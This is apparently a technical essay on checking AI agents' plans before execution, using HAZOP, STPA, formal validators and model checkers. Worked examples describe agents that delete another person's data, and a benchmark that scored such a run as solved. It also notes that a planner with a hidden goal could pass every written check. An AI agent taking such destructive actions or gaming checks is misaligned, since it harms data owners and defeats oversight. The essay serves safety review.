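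The analysts then identify hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. One example is two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation. The analysts invert each hazard to get a constraint, here that aircraft must keep the minimum separation. They can add another constraint for when prevention fails, for example that someone must detect the violation and act to prevent a collision.

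For the shared drive, one loss is that the firm can't produce a signed contract in a dispute. The hazard is a moment when no readable copy of a contract exists. The constraint is that every contract less than seven years old must have at least one readable copy at all times. The follow-up constraint is that if a copy disappears, someone must notice while it can still be recovered.

Leveson and Thomas's advice on wording also suits reviewers of plans:

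- A loss shouldn't mention a cause, such as human error.
- A hazard shouldn't include the word "unsafe", because the purpose of writing it down is to define what unsafe means.
- More than about seven to ten hazards is a sign of too much detail.
- A constraint should state a condition and leave the solution open. A manager who writes "make a backup first" might approve a plan that puts the backup on the same drive.

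STPA uses something like guide words in its third step, when analysts ask what happens if someone omits an action, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon. By then they have a list of losses to judge the answers against.

Leveson and Thomas warn that people trained in other methods tend to write hazards as deviations from specified functions. They object because the specification may be wrong. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was supposed to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected a landing. Unfolding the legs also produced false signals, which was expected, but nobody had included this in the software requirements. The engines shut down 40 metres above the surface even though no component had failed.

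The handbook also reports that in every comparison with HAZOP and other traditional techniques, STPA found all the accident scenarios they found and many more, at lower cost. Leveson developed the theory behind STPA, and the handbook cites only workshop presentations to support this claim, so I would not choose a method based on it. The case for starting from losses doesn't depend on the claim, because it follows from the need to check the plan against a standard outside it.

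Listing losses can take a lot of work, but language models can do some of it. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. Analysing the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. One hazard they might otherwise have missed was that the app could recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions.

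Fifty hazards is far above the handbook's limit, and Hong and colleagues still needed developers to decide which ones mattered. They also didn't measure how many hazards the model missed. A manager could likewise use a model to suggest losses, but should do so before giving it the plan, and preferably with a different model from the one that wrote the plan. A model that left old contracts out of the plan may also leave them out of the standard.

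### Two standards for road vehicles

The car industry has separate International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards for systems that malfunction and systems that work as designed but still cause harm. ISO 26262 covers only hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour" of a vehicle's safety-related electrical and electronic systems (ISO, 2018). A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality, defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies in the specification or in the equipment's performance (ISO, 2022). ISO 21448 excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers.

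*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) gives an example close to a plan fault. A person drives a car remotely over a wireless connection, and the car brakes if the connection drops. The brakes and software work as intended, but the car behind may run into it. In simulation, the chance of such a collision was not negligible. The paper treats this as an insufficiency of specification under ISO 21448, because the designers chose a response that can't deal safely with a foreseeable situation. Testing whether the car brakes when the connection drops would not reveal the problem.

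ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 don't match execution faults and plan faults exactly. ISO 21448 also covers equipment that reaches its limits, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes sensor problems caused by airborne particles and stray reflections under that standard. The same paper assigns firmware crashes to ISO 26262, although a crash can come from a programmer's design error. A sensor that drifts out of calibration with age may belong under either standard.

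Even so, the reason for having two standards applies to plans. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that ISO 21448 keeps functional insufficiencies separate from faults because they need different measures. The paper criticizes the extra work engineers must then do to keep the two sets of documents consistent. A small team reviewing an agent's plan can avoid most of that work by keeping one worksheet, provided the team separately checks whether the plan would cause harm if everything went as written.

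### When a plan is valid

Researchers in automated planning have a precise definition of a correct plan. They describe the world at any moment as a state, which is the set of facts that are true at that moment. Each action has preconditions, facts that must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, facts that it makes true or false. Starting from an initial state s₀, the actions a₁ to aₙ produce the states s₁ to sₙ. The plan is valid if it meets three conditions:

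- Every precondition of each action aᵢ is true in sᵢ₋₁, the state just before it.
- Every fact in the goal is true in the final state, sₙ.
- None of the states s₀ to sₙ is forbidden.

Many checkers test only preconditions and the goal. The one in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), for instance, checks each action's preconditions against the current state and checks the goal at the end. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, uses a broader version of the third condition. It writes π ⊨ φ to mean that the plan π satisfies a safety property φ, which can apply to the whole sequence. One such property is that a user must log in before seeing any data.

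The goal and starting facts in this definition come directly from the external standard, and the standard's unacceptable outcomes become forbidden states. The reviewer can also treat any action on an untouchable item as forbidden. The standard doesn't include each action's preconditions and effects, so someone who knows how the tools behave has to supply them.

Suppose the manager rejects the original plan for the shared drive and the agent offers a more careful one that copies the old files to an archive disk before deleting them. At the start, the originals are on the drive, and the archive disk is connected and has enough room. The goal is to free space on the drive. The forbidden state is that the originals are gone and nobody has verified the copies.

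| Step | Preconditions | Effects | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the old files to the archive disk | Originals on drive; archive connected | Copies exist | Originals on drive; archive connected; copies exist |
| 2. Disconnect the archive disk to protect it | Archive connected | Archive no longer connected | Originals on drive; copies exist |
| 3. Compare each copy with its original | Originals on drive; archive connected; copies exist | Copies verified | Not reached, because the archive isn't connected |
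| 4. Delete the originals permanently | Originals on drive | Originals gone; space free | Not reached |

Each step is reasonable in isolation, but Step 2 removes a fact that Step 3 requires. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that actions in models' plans often look reasonable but violate preconditions. Swapping Steps 2 and 3 makes the plan valid, because the copies are then verified before the disk comes out and the deletion leaves verified copies behind.

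The example also shows why a checker should test for forbidden states. If the agent reacts to the failure by skipping Step 3, nothing prevents Step 4, because a drive will delete files whether or not anyone has verified a copy. A shorter plan that leaves out the comparison would be worse. All its preconditions hold and it frees the space, so a checker that tests only preconditions and the goal would accept it.

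### Validators and model checkers

Software can do this bookkeeping for much longer plans. The standard tool is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), which works on plans written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL task has a domain file, which defines the kinds of objects and the actions, and a problem file, which describes the particular case (*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, 2025). In a delivery task, the domain file would define what driving a truck requires, and the problem file would record where the truck and the package are.

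VAL simulates the plan one action at a time and reports whether it is valid. If the plan is invalid, VAL also identifies the first action whose preconditions fail, according to *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026). In the archive plan, that would be Step 3. In *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, Howey, Long and Fox also used VAL on space-operations plans that people and software built together.

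A validator is useful only if it supports the language features a task needs. VAL didn't support some of the PDDL features needed for the tasks in *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025), so the paper introduced its own test, which distinguishes plans whose steps are executable from plans that also reach the goal. Reviewers should make the same distinction, because an agent can complete every step without an error message and still not reach the goal.

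VAL checks one sequence of actions from one starting state, whereas a model checker explores every sequence that a description allows. Model checkers therefore suit procedures with branches or with steps that operators might take in different orders. The user states a rule in a formal language, typically a temporal logic in which G means "always" and F means "eventually". The checker either finds that the rule holds in every sequence or produces a counterexample, a specific sequence that breaks it.

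The alkylation procedure shows how this could work in a plant. An engineer would describe each valve as open or closed and the charge pump as on or off, then add the written steps and a rule that the pump must never run while the feed line is closed. If the steps were in their original order, the checker would report a violation between Step 2, which closes the valves, and Step 3, which stops the pump. It would find this without an experienced operator present, but someone who knew about pumps would have to write the rule first.

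The checker can miss a leak if the description omits part of the plant, such as the bypass valves. Suppose the engineer asks whether olefin can still reach a reactor after Step 2. If the description includes the bypass lines and lets them start open, the checker will find the leak that the HAZOP team found, but if the engineer forgets them, the checker will report that no olefin can get through.

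Large systems and long plans are also harder to check. Twenty valves that can each be open or closed have more than a million combinations, and every extra valve doubles the number. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, which is enough for many office jobs but not for software tasks with hundreds of actions.

### Checking plans that language models write

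Agents usually write plans in ordinary language, so someone has to translate a plan and its standard before a formal checker can use them. Dantas and colleagues call this translation the bottleneck. On one benchmark, GPT-4o turned descriptions of tasks into PDDL that followed the rules of the language 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o is old, and newer models probably translate better. But the software may still accept a bad translation, check the plan against the wrong requirements, and report no problems.

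Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, tested the whole process with GPT-5. The model translated each plan and its goal into input for the model checker NuSMV, which determined whether the plan was valid. For comparison, they also asked GPT-5 to judge the plans directly. The test used a simplified version of PlanBench, a public set of planning problems with known correct answers.

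About 7% of the translations were unusable. NuSMV's verdicts on the rest were right 95.9% of the time. GPT-5 without the model checker was right on 99.6% of all the plans and took about a third as long. The published rates imply that translation followed by model checking approved about 87% of all the valid plans, while GPT-5 alone approved nearly all of them. Both methods approved fewer than 1% of the invalid plans.

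On small problems with fully stated rules, the formal step reduced accuracy. Ramani and colleagues still prefer it because a direct judgment comes with no guarantee. I think this is only partly right, because a proof about a translated plan guarantees something about the translation, and they found cases in which GPT-5's translation passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. The formal version is most useful when a person can read it. The manager could read the table for the archive plan in a couple of minutes and object to any precondition that looked wrong.

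Translation is easier when developers fix an agent's possible steps in advance as a workflow. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, which extracts the workflow from the agent's software and checks it before anyone runs it. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule requiring a human checkpoint. The check took less than a second even for workflows with 5,000 nodes. The sample is small, and the method can't check plans that an agent makes while running.

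Checkers can also send a bad plan back for repair. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), a model got one chance to fix a plan that failed validation. Afterwards, the plan was still invalid in 23% of turns with the small open model gpt-oss-20b, 19% with Qwen3-32B and 4% with GPT-5 mini. The differences suggest that stronger models leave fewer invalid plans for a validator to catch, though a second repair attempt would have lowered all three figures.

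*SafeInferCom* (2026), a paper on robots, describes a verifier that checks candidate plans while the model is still reasoning, because further reasoning may replace a valid plan with an invalid one. For the same reason, a reviewer should check the final version of a plan rather than an earlier draft.

### Simulations and dry runs

A validator relies on a written description of what each action does, but a simulation or a dry run can reveal effects that nobody described. Many command-line tools have an option that prints what a command would do without doing it. The manager could ask the agent for a list of every file that Step 2 would delete, with its size and folder, and search the list for contracts.

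Of the good checks for the shared drive, this one takes the least effort, and it would probably catch the fault. It works best alongside the standard, because a list of 9,000 file names means little to someone who doesn't know what to look for. The list also goes out of date, so if the agent deletes the files a week later, the manager should first compare the list with a new one.

With a simulator, a reviewer can find the exact point where a plan goes wrong. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* did this by simulating each step and looking for the first place where the model's account of the task differed from the true state. A reviewer without a simulator can instead ask the agent to write down what it expects to be true after each step. In the archive plan, "archive disk disconnected" would then appear directly above a step that reads from that disk.

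Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, propose a similar exercise for the whole plan, called envisioning. After planning, the agent considers what all its proposed actions would do together, what would happen if one failed, and whether that failure would break a policy. This is meant to catch steps that are harmful only in combination. The paper reports no experiments, but the archive plan shows why it is useful to consider failures, since skipping one failed step there leads directly to the forbidden state.

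A checker can also learn from past runs. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, trained one to label each action an agent proposes before the agent takes it. The labels include "precondition not met", "repeated action" and "illegal action". Across four sets of tasks and three agents, the checker chose the right label 62% to 93% of the time, compared with 4% to 48% for GPT-4o given no examples. When agents received the warnings and could reconsider, their pass rate improved by 14.69% on average.

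The agents ran on small or older models, such as GPT-4o mini, which had plenty of room to improve. The checker also needs labelled runs on similar tasks. A company that processes thousands of similar refunds could collect these, but the office manager, who clears out the drive every few years, could not.

### Faults that pass every check

The most basic limitation is that a check can rely on a false description of the world. Bellay and colleagues imagine a tool labeled "deliver pizza" that actually fires a cannon. An agent that trusts the label could write a plan that satisfies every formal condition and still fires the cannon. The table in the archive example contains a milder error of this kind. It lists "copies verified" as the effect of Step 3, as though the comparison always succeeded. If some copies are corrupt, a plan that passed the check will still delete the originals. The plan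 needs a branch for corrupt copies, and a reviewer will add one only after noticing that the table omits this possibility.

The goal can also be wrong. Suppose staff can't save their work because each person has reached an individual storage limit. The plan could safely free 200 GB and still leave them unable to save. The manager's standard offers some protection because it mentions saving work as well as free space. The formal version kept only the free space, which was easier to express, so a reviewer should also compare the finished plan with the original wording.

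Unwritten constraints are probably the hardest to deal with. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, a systematic search for plans beat model-written planning by 9.8 percentage points even on tasks where the model never produced an invalid plan. The paper attributes much of the gap on one group of tasks to plans that passed validation but changed things unnecessarily or in the wrong order. A reviewer can look for such problems by listing every change the plan would make and asking which part of the goal requires it. For example, the manager's standard wouldn't forbid the archive plan from also renaming folders, but doing so could break links in other people's spreadsheets.

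A reviewer who compares a plan with a standard also can't tell why the planner chose that plan. A planner that has a different goal, by design or through its training, could meet every written condition and still pursue that goal wherever the conditions leave it a choice.

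## Questioning the plan, with a worked example

An external standard defines what would count as a fault in a plan, but a reviewer still has to find the faults. Someone who reads the steps in order and compares each with the standard can spend an hour on details without asking whether the whole approach makes sense. It helps to ask about the whole plan first:

- Is this the right approach?
- What else would reach the goal?
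- What is missing?

If the plan survives those, four more questions apply to each step:

- Why is it here?
- What must already be true?
- What else does it change?
- Can anyone undo it?

This order saves time. If the office manager decides that the firm should buy a bigger disk, nobody needs to work out which files the agent should delete.

### Questions older than the guide words

HAZOP grew out of critical examination, a technique for questioning management decisions that was popular at ICI in the 1960s. According to *Trevor Kletz*, an article in The Chemical Engineer, production manager Ken Gee tried it on the design of a new phenol plant, and spent three days a week for four months examining every aspect of the design. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, dates the phenol work to 1964 and traces it to method study, the practice of questioning how people do a job to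 find a better way. He says the first trial of the finished method took place in 1968, on a boiler plant.

Lihou (1990), in *The Role of Hazops in Getting It Right First Time*, recalls that Elliott and Owen of ICI presented the keywords of critical examination as "what", "how", "when" and "where", and recommended adding "why" to stimulate further thought. Lihou wanted design teams to return to this kind of questioning before beginning a detailed HAZOP. For each major item of equipment, the team would ask what it was meant to achieve, how it might fail, what could cause the failure, how to prevent it, and why this was the best way to achieve the aim.

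Answering the last question requires thinking of at least one other way. Guide words don't prompt that comparison, because they only generate deviations from the design the team already has. Lihou found that teams following the standard HAZOP sequence mostly left such questions out. He also noted that when a detailed review reveals a fault in the basic concept, the project often can't afford to change it. That is a much weaker excuse for keeping a flawed plan when an agent can write another in a minute.

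A HAZOP can reasonably leave out these questions when earlier studies have covered them. Crawley describes HAZOP as an audit and thinks the project team should have dealt with the major problems in earlier studies. ICI made it the third study in a series of six. An agent's plan usually has no earlier studies, so the reviewer has to ask the early questions too. To keep the review from turning into a design meeting, the reviewer can name one alternative, judge both it and the plan against the standard, and send the plan back if the alternative is clearly better.

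Crawley gives one case in which reviewers of a written procedure questioned the procedure itself. After a fatal accident at a plant where workers used written instructions to control the rate and order of chemical additions, he and a colleague revised the industry's guide to HAZOP. An analysis of a procedure in the 2015 edition led to the unexpected conclusion that the original procedure was dangerous. He remarks that this analysis in some respects returned to HAZOP's roots in method study.

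To answer the third question, about what is missing, reviewers need something to compare the plan with. Lihou describes a team reviewing a pipe on an offshore oil platform. The operating instructions mentioned only one valve, labelled D, but the drawing showed a second valve with no label. The team concluded that operators probably left the second valve open, so anyone who opened D by accident could release hot oil. For an agent's plan, the equivalent of the drawing is an inventory of what the agent can reach, such as the folders on a disk, their owners, and the programs that use them.

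### Four questions for each step

A complete answer to "Why is it here?" must cover everything the step is for. Crawley gives the example of a drain for removing oil from a refrigeration system. The drain had a spring-loaded valve that kept air out as intended, but the spring was stronger than the pressure behind the oil, so no oil could leave. A team that asked only whether the valve would keep air out would have found no fault. The symbol on the drawing didn't show what type of valve it was, and Crawley counts the case among HAZOP's failures.

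The question "What must already be true?" is close to one of the planning errors in predictive human error analysis (PHEA), a method for listing the errors people could make in a task. *Quantitative and Qualitative Prediction of Human Error in Safety Assessments* (Embrey, 1992) describes PHEA as one stage of a larger framework for chemical plants. PHEA has 26 types of error in six groups: ten of action, six of checking, three of retrieving information, three of passing it on, two of selection, and two of planning. The two planning errors are "plan preconditions ignored" and "incorrect plan executed".

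In PHEA, a plan is a rule for when and in what order to do the parts of a task. *Qualitative and Quantitative Prediction of Human Error in Risk Assessment* gives the example of filling a road tanker with chlorine. To prepare the tanker, the operator verifies that it is empty and checks its weight, in either order, then enters the target weight, prepares the filling line, and connects it. An operator who connects the line without doing the checks has ignored the plan's preconditions, while one who follows the rule for a different tanker has executed an incorrect plan.

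In both cases the fault is in how someone used a plan. PHEA's list has no entry for a plan whose author never thought of a necessary precondition, which is the more worrying case with an agent. A reviewer can adapt the first entry by asking which preconditions the planner ignored.

*THEA*, by Fields, Harrison and Wright, comes closer to what a plan reviewer needs. It contains 18 questions for designers of aircraft cockpits and other interactive systems, starting with the user's goals and plans before moving to actions and perception. It distinguishes a faulty plan, which doesn't achieve the goal, from an impossible one, which nobody can carry out, for instance because it relies on a menu item that doesn't exist. Fields, Harrison and Wright also warn that people may follow a familiar plan without noticing what is unusual about the situation. A language model could easily make the same mistake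 when a disk is full, since deleting old files is good advice in most such cases.

The question "What else does it change?" covers side effects, including effects on other people's work. In one of Fields and colleagues' scenarios, birds disable two engines of an aircraft flying low over water. One pilot tries to get more power while the other follows the drill for shutting down the damaged engines. Each pilot's actions are reasonable, but their goals conflict. When an agent changes something on a shared system, the reviewer should ask who else depends on it.

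The last question, whether anyone can undo the step, has precedents in Lihou and Crawley. One of Lihou's meanings for the guide word "reverse" is that operators must reverse an operation to return to a safe state. Crawley recommends that teams identify a safe position to retreat to after an upset. A reviewer of an agent's plan can mark the last point from which retreat is possible and make sure the important checks come before it.

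### Guide words for faults in the plan

These seven questions are enough for most plans. When a fault could do serious damage, the reviewer can search each step more closely by redefining the HAZOP guide words to apply to what the planner wrote. For the shared drive, the reviewer would ordinarily use "more" to consider whether the agent might delete newer files as well, but would use the redefined "more" to consider whether the step might delete too much even if the agent follows it exactly.

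| Guide word | Meaning when applied to the plan | Example from the shared drive |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The plan lacks a step or precaution that the goal or limits require | Nobody asks the finance director which files the firm must keep |
| Skip | No part of the goal requires this step | The agent renames folders while archiving them |
| Part of | The step covers only some of the cases it should | A search for "contract" in file names misses scanned contracts |
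| More | The step does more than the goal requires | The agent deletes 900 GB when staff need 200 GB |
| Less | The step does too little to reach the goal | The agent frees 50 GB |
| Out of sequence | The written order is wrong | The agent disconnects the archive disk before comparing the copies |
| As well as | The step has an effect that the plan doesn't mention | Moving a folder breaks links in other people's spreadsheets |
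| Other than | The step uses the wrong object, method or test for its purpose | The agent treats the date someone last opened a file as a measure of its importance |
| Reverse | Nobody can undo the step, and the plan offers no way back | The agent empties the recycle bin |

"Missing" keeps Bridges and Clark's meaning, but it is now required and applies to the whole plan as well as to the gap before a step. "Reverse" builds on Lihou's definition. The other seven definitions are untested. They are also new, although the list that Haugen and Rausand adapted from Kirwan also applies several guide words to the text of a procedure.

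The definitions overlap, so a reviewer could reasonably file the search for "contract" under "part of" or "other than", and it doesn't matter which. Some words won't fit some steps, as in an ordinary HAZOP. More importantly, all nine words depend on the standard. Without a stated goal of 200 GB, the reviewer can't tell whether 900 GB is too much.

### Steps that only check

Bridges and Clark's rule is not to analyse steps that begin with "check", "verify", "ensure" or "inspect". They compare such steps to a relief valve, which a HAZOP team doesn't analyse separately because it already appears in the worksheet as a safeguard against high pressure.

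The rule saves time in a plant where people have validated the procedure and know that the checks work. A reviewer of an agent's plan should drop it for two reasons. First, the plan may lack a check it needs, and the reviewer may not notice because the team fills in the safeguards column only after someone has thought of a deviation. When the step itself is the fault, there is no deviation to start from. Second, a check may exist but test nothing useful, and listing it in the worksheet as a safeguard makes the plan look safer than it is.

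PHEA's six checking errors are a good list of what to look for, if the reviewer applies them to the planner. Suppose the office manager's agent proposes to check the backup before deleting anything. Its plan could:

- omit the check;
- make an incomplete check, such as looking at one folder;
- make the right check on the wrong object, such as another drive's backup;
- make the wrong check on the right object, such as confirming that last night's backup job ran without confirming that it copied the contracts;
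- check at the wrong time, such as a week before the deletion;
- make the wrong check on the wrong object.

A check that works in one situation can also be useless in another. Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, a HAZOP team had decided that a high-level switch on a column wasn't critical, reasoning that instruments in neighbouring units would reveal a problem and that operators on their rounds would notice a high level in the sight glass. Bridges and Clark point out that this reasoning applied to normal running. During start-up, crews routinely filled the column above the switch, and they expected readings in the neighbouring units to swing.

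The wording of a check can also hide the actions it involves. In the chlorine example, "verify tanker is empty" consists of opening a test valve, testing for chlorine, and closing the valve. A team that skipped the step because it begins with "verify" would never ask what happens if the test valve stays open. "Ensure" is worse because it can mean either checking something or changing it, so an agent told to ensure that a disk has 300 GB free might reasonably start deleting files.

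Two questions expose most empty checks. What result would make the agent stop? Would the result be different if the agent were about to cause the loss the check is supposed to prevent?

A good check helps only if it happens, so it is useful to ask, as Fields and colleagues do, whether the user can achieve the goal without completing all the sub-goals. People leave their cards in photocopiers because they can get their copies without retrieving the card. Some cash machines avoid this by making customers take the card before the money. An agent can usually free disk space without checking anything first, so the plan should make the deletion depend on the result of the check.

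### A plan to free disk space

In Rahman and colleagues' example of the deleted experiment, an agent building a software project decided partway through the run to delete the folder. Each step was reasonable on its own. The invented case below puts the same decision in a written plan that someone could review beforehand.

A research group has a server whose data disk is full. One of the researchers asks an agent to free 300 GB so that a software build can finish tonight. The largest folder on the disk takes up 900 GB. It belongs to a colleague and contains the only copy of an experiment that has been running for weeks, which the researcher doesn't know. The agent proposes this plan:

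1. Check how much space is free on the data disk.
2. List the folders on the disk by size.
3. Choose the largest folder that isn't part of the build.
4. Check that no program has a file open in that folder.
5. Delete the disk's snapshots, so that deleted files stop taking up space.
6. Delete the chosen folder.
7. Verify that at least 300 GB is free.
8. Restart the build and report success.

A snapshot records the disk at an earlier moment, and an administrator can restore deleted files from it. Those files keep taking up space until someone deletes the snapshot too, so Step 5 serves a purpose.

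Before reading the plan, the researcher wrote a short standard. The build must finish tonight, nobody may lose data that exists nowhere else, and the agent must not touch another person's files without asking. The disk has 4 GB free, and nobody has checked whether it is backed up.

### Reviewing the plan twice

The first review looks for execution faults. Under Bridges and Clark's rule, the team leaves out Steps 1, 4 and 7 because they begin with "check" or "verify". It applies the ordinary guide words to the other five and finds several problems. For example, the agent might mistype the path in Step 6 and delete the folder above the one it chose, so the team recommends printing the full path before deleting anything.

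When the team lists safeguards against a mistyped path, somebody will probably suggest the snapshots and then notice that Step 5 has just deleted them. The team would then recommend deleting the folder first and keeping the snapshots until someone has confirmed that the agent deleted the folder it chose. The team would have found a plan fault using an ordinary procedural HAZOP, much as the team at the alkylation unit found that the pump should stop first.

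After the team makes all these corrections, the agent will delete the folder it chose, from the correct disk and in a better order, but the experiment will still be lost.

The second review is for plan faults and starts with the approach. The researcher needs space for a build tonight, which doesn't obviously require deleting anything. The agent could run the build on another disk, which is clearly better if one has room. It could also clear the build's own old output, but those files would remain in the snapshots, so it would still have to carry out Step 5. The plan is also missing steps to find out who owns the chosen folder and whether another copy exists.

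That is enough to send the plan back, perhaps after ten minutes. Continuing through the steps shows how differently the two reviews treat them.

| Step | If the agent departs from it | If the agent follows it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check free space | Not reviewed | No fault; the figure is a useful baseline |
| 2. List folders by size | The agent lists the wrong disk | The list omits owners and other copies |
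| 3. Choose the largest folder outside the build | The agent picks a folder that the build needs | Size is no guide to whether anyone needs the folder |
| 4. Check for open files | Not reviewed | The experiment passes the check whenever it isn't saving data |
| 5. Delete the snapshots | The agent also deletes another disk's snapshots | Nobody can restore the folder after Step 6 |
| 6. Delete the folder | A mistyped path deletes too much; missing permissions stop the deletion halfway | The agent destroys the only copy of the experiment, and frees 600 GB more than the build needs |
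| 7. Verify 300 GB free | Not reviewed | Deleting any folder of that size would satisfy this check |
| 8. Restart the build and report success | The agent forgets to restart the build | The agent doesn't name the folder, so its owner finds out late |

Checking for open files in step 4 provides almost no protection. Suppose the experiment opens its files for five minutes every six hours to save its progress. An agent checking at a random moment would find no open files 98.6% of the time. If the researcher had thought there was a 20% chance that the folder held such an experiment, a passed check should lower that only to 19.8%. Asking the folder's owner would settle whether it holds one.

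Step 7 is a good test of whether the agent has reached its goal, but it doesn't check whether the agent has done harm. The benchmark in Rahman and colleagues' example had the same weakness, since it scored the run as solved.

A stricter execution review might also have left out Steps 2 and 3, because they change nothing on the disk. At the Phillips works in Pasadena, the team analysed only the steps that changed the state of the system. Here, that filter and the rule on checking steps would leave only Steps 5, 6 and 8. They would remove the steps that most need review, because the agent decides which folder to delete in Step 3 and misses its last chance to find out about the experiment in Step 4.

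Plan review also has gaps, since it didn't reveal the mistyped path or the missing permissions, either of which could cause serious damage even with a sound plan. But if the agent runs the build on another disk, both problems disappear along with the deletion. The example can't show how often either kind of review succeeds with real plans, because its faults were put there deliberately.

### What a review costs

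At the Phillips team's rate of eight to nine minutes a step, applying the ordinary guide words to all eight steps of the disk plan would take 69 minutes. Nobody has published a rate for the redefined guide words. If the time grows in proportion to the number of words, using nine instead of seven would take about 11 minutes a step, or another 88 minutes. Both reviews together would then take a little over two and a half hours. A team of five would spend 13 person-hours on a plan that the agent might carry out in a few minutes.

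Plants can justify a review because crews then use the procedure for years, and because reviews find problems. Bridges and Clark report that one chemical complex with more than 3,000 relief valves resized about 3% of them to cope with accidents identified only by analyzing non-routine work. With a one-off plan, a single run has to justify the whole review.

A review is worth its cost if

p × d × L > C

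where p is the chance that the plan has a serious fault, d is the chance that the review finds it, L is the loss it would cause, and C is the cost of the review. Suppose the lost experiment would take 120 working hours to repeat, 5% of such plans have a fault like this, and a review finds half of them. The review then saves three hours on average. This justifies one person spending two and a half hours, but not a team spending 13. If the worst loss were ten hours of work, the review would be worth only 15 minutes.

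The number of plans is also a problem. An organisation whose agents produce 20 eight-step plans a day would need 23 hours of meetings a day to review them all at the Phillips rate. Reviewing every action would take even longer, because the runs that Rahman and colleagues collected from the computer terminal averaged 33 steps, or 4.7 hours of review each.

### Choosing which plans to review in full

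Bridges and Clark solve a similar problem by matching the method to the hazard, using methods that range from the full set of guide words to a single reading of the whole procedure. They recommend this partly because newly trained leaders tend to overdo the analysis.

The same tiers suit agents' plans. In the lightest tier, the reviewer asks only what the worst result could be if the agent does exactly what the plan says. In the middle tier, the reviewer asks the seven questions. The full tier adds the redefined guide words and, once the plan has passed, an ordinary review for execution faults.

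To decide which tasks deserve detailed analysis, *Qualitative and Quantitative Prediction of Human Error in Risk Assessment* offers a task criticality index. An analyst rates three things from 1 to 5: how severe the hazard is (S), how easily the task could release it (R), and how frequently people do the task (F). The index runs from 0 to 1:

(S × R × F − 1) / 124

This index works badly for one-off plans. The disk plan scores 5 for severity, 5 for release and 1 for frequency, which gives an index of 0.19. A daily job that compresses old log files might score 2, 3 and 5, which gives 0.23, so the less harmful job would get the closer review. Frequency belongs in the index for a plant because one review protects every later use of the procedure. If each plan gets its own review and runs once, the reviewer can drop F and use (S × R − 1) / 24. The disk plan then scores 1 and the log job 0.21.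 If an agent will run the same plan every night, the reviewer should keep F.

Someone other than the planner should choose the ratings, because an agent that overlooked the experiment would also rate the severity too low. Basing the ratings on what the agent could reach is safer. If the agent has permission to delete anything on the disk, S should reflect the most valuable thing there.

Embrey warns that his quick screening stage may overlook significant hazards, and that people easily underestimate the indirect effects of errors in maintenance and plant changes. He distinguishes active errors, which lead directly to harm, from latent errors, which leave a system vulnerable if something else goes wrong later.

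Step 5 of the disk plan could be a latent fault in a different plan. Suppose an agent proposes a plan on Monday whose only step is to delete old snapshots. No one loses a file, so the plan looks suitable for the lightest tier. On Wednesday another agent deletes a folder by mistake, and the administrator has nothing to restore it from. A reviewer who looked only for immediate harm would have approved Monday's plan. Any plan that removes a backup, an alarm, a log or another safeguard should get a full review, even if it has only one step.

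## Finding out whether reviewers catch plan faults

The estimated value of reviewing the disk plan rested on a guess that the reviewer would find half of all serious faults. Studies of people and models suggest that the true figure can be much lower and depends heavily on what the reviewer knows that the planner didn't. An organisation can measure it by planting faults in plans and counting how many its reviewers find.

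### Why mistakes are harder to notice than slips

People who make a slip often notice at once that they did something they didn't intend. When they make a mistake, their action matches their intention, so they usually find out only when the result looks odd or somebody else objects.

Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, describes an experiment by Allwood in which 16 people solved two statistics problems while thinking aloud. They noticed 87% of their execution errors (mistakes in carrying out a method) but only 52% of their method errors (mistakes in choosing one). Nearly all of this difference came from errors they noticed suddenly and unprompted, which was how they caught 64% of execution errors and 23% of method errors. A strange result made them suspicious about equally often for both kinds (22% and 26%). This is a problem for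 plan review, because a plan awaiting approval hasn't produced any results that could make reviewers suspicious.

A later experiment by Rizzo and colleagues, which Alexander also describes, had less clear-cut findings. In one condition, people searching a database missed 16% of their slips and lapses and 18% of the mistakes they made while working out something new. In the other, they missed 5% of the slips and lapses and 32% of the mistakes. In both conditions, they caught more of these mistakes by noticing odd results than in any other way.

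Alexander's own study covered 245 incidents that pilots reported to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, an American database. She classed 20% of the errors as slips, 41% as lapses and 39% as mistakes. In one slip, a captain understood he should descend to 8,000 feet but entered 3,000. In one mistake, a captain waited for the aircraft to call out 30 and 20 feet before he raised the nose to land. He didn't know the system skips those callouts when the aircraft is descending too fast, and he landed very hard.

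Air traffic controllers detected 53% of the errors, the pilot who had made the error 24%, the other pilot 19%, and ground staff the rest. These proportions did not differ significantly between slips, lapses and mistakes, so the incidents don't directly show that mistakes are harder to detect. Alexander infers this from the small number of slips, arguing that pilots correct most slips before there is anything to report. That is plausible, but a database of reported incidents can't confirm it. The controllers' share is inflated because pilots tend to file reports to gain immunity for violations that a controller has already seen.

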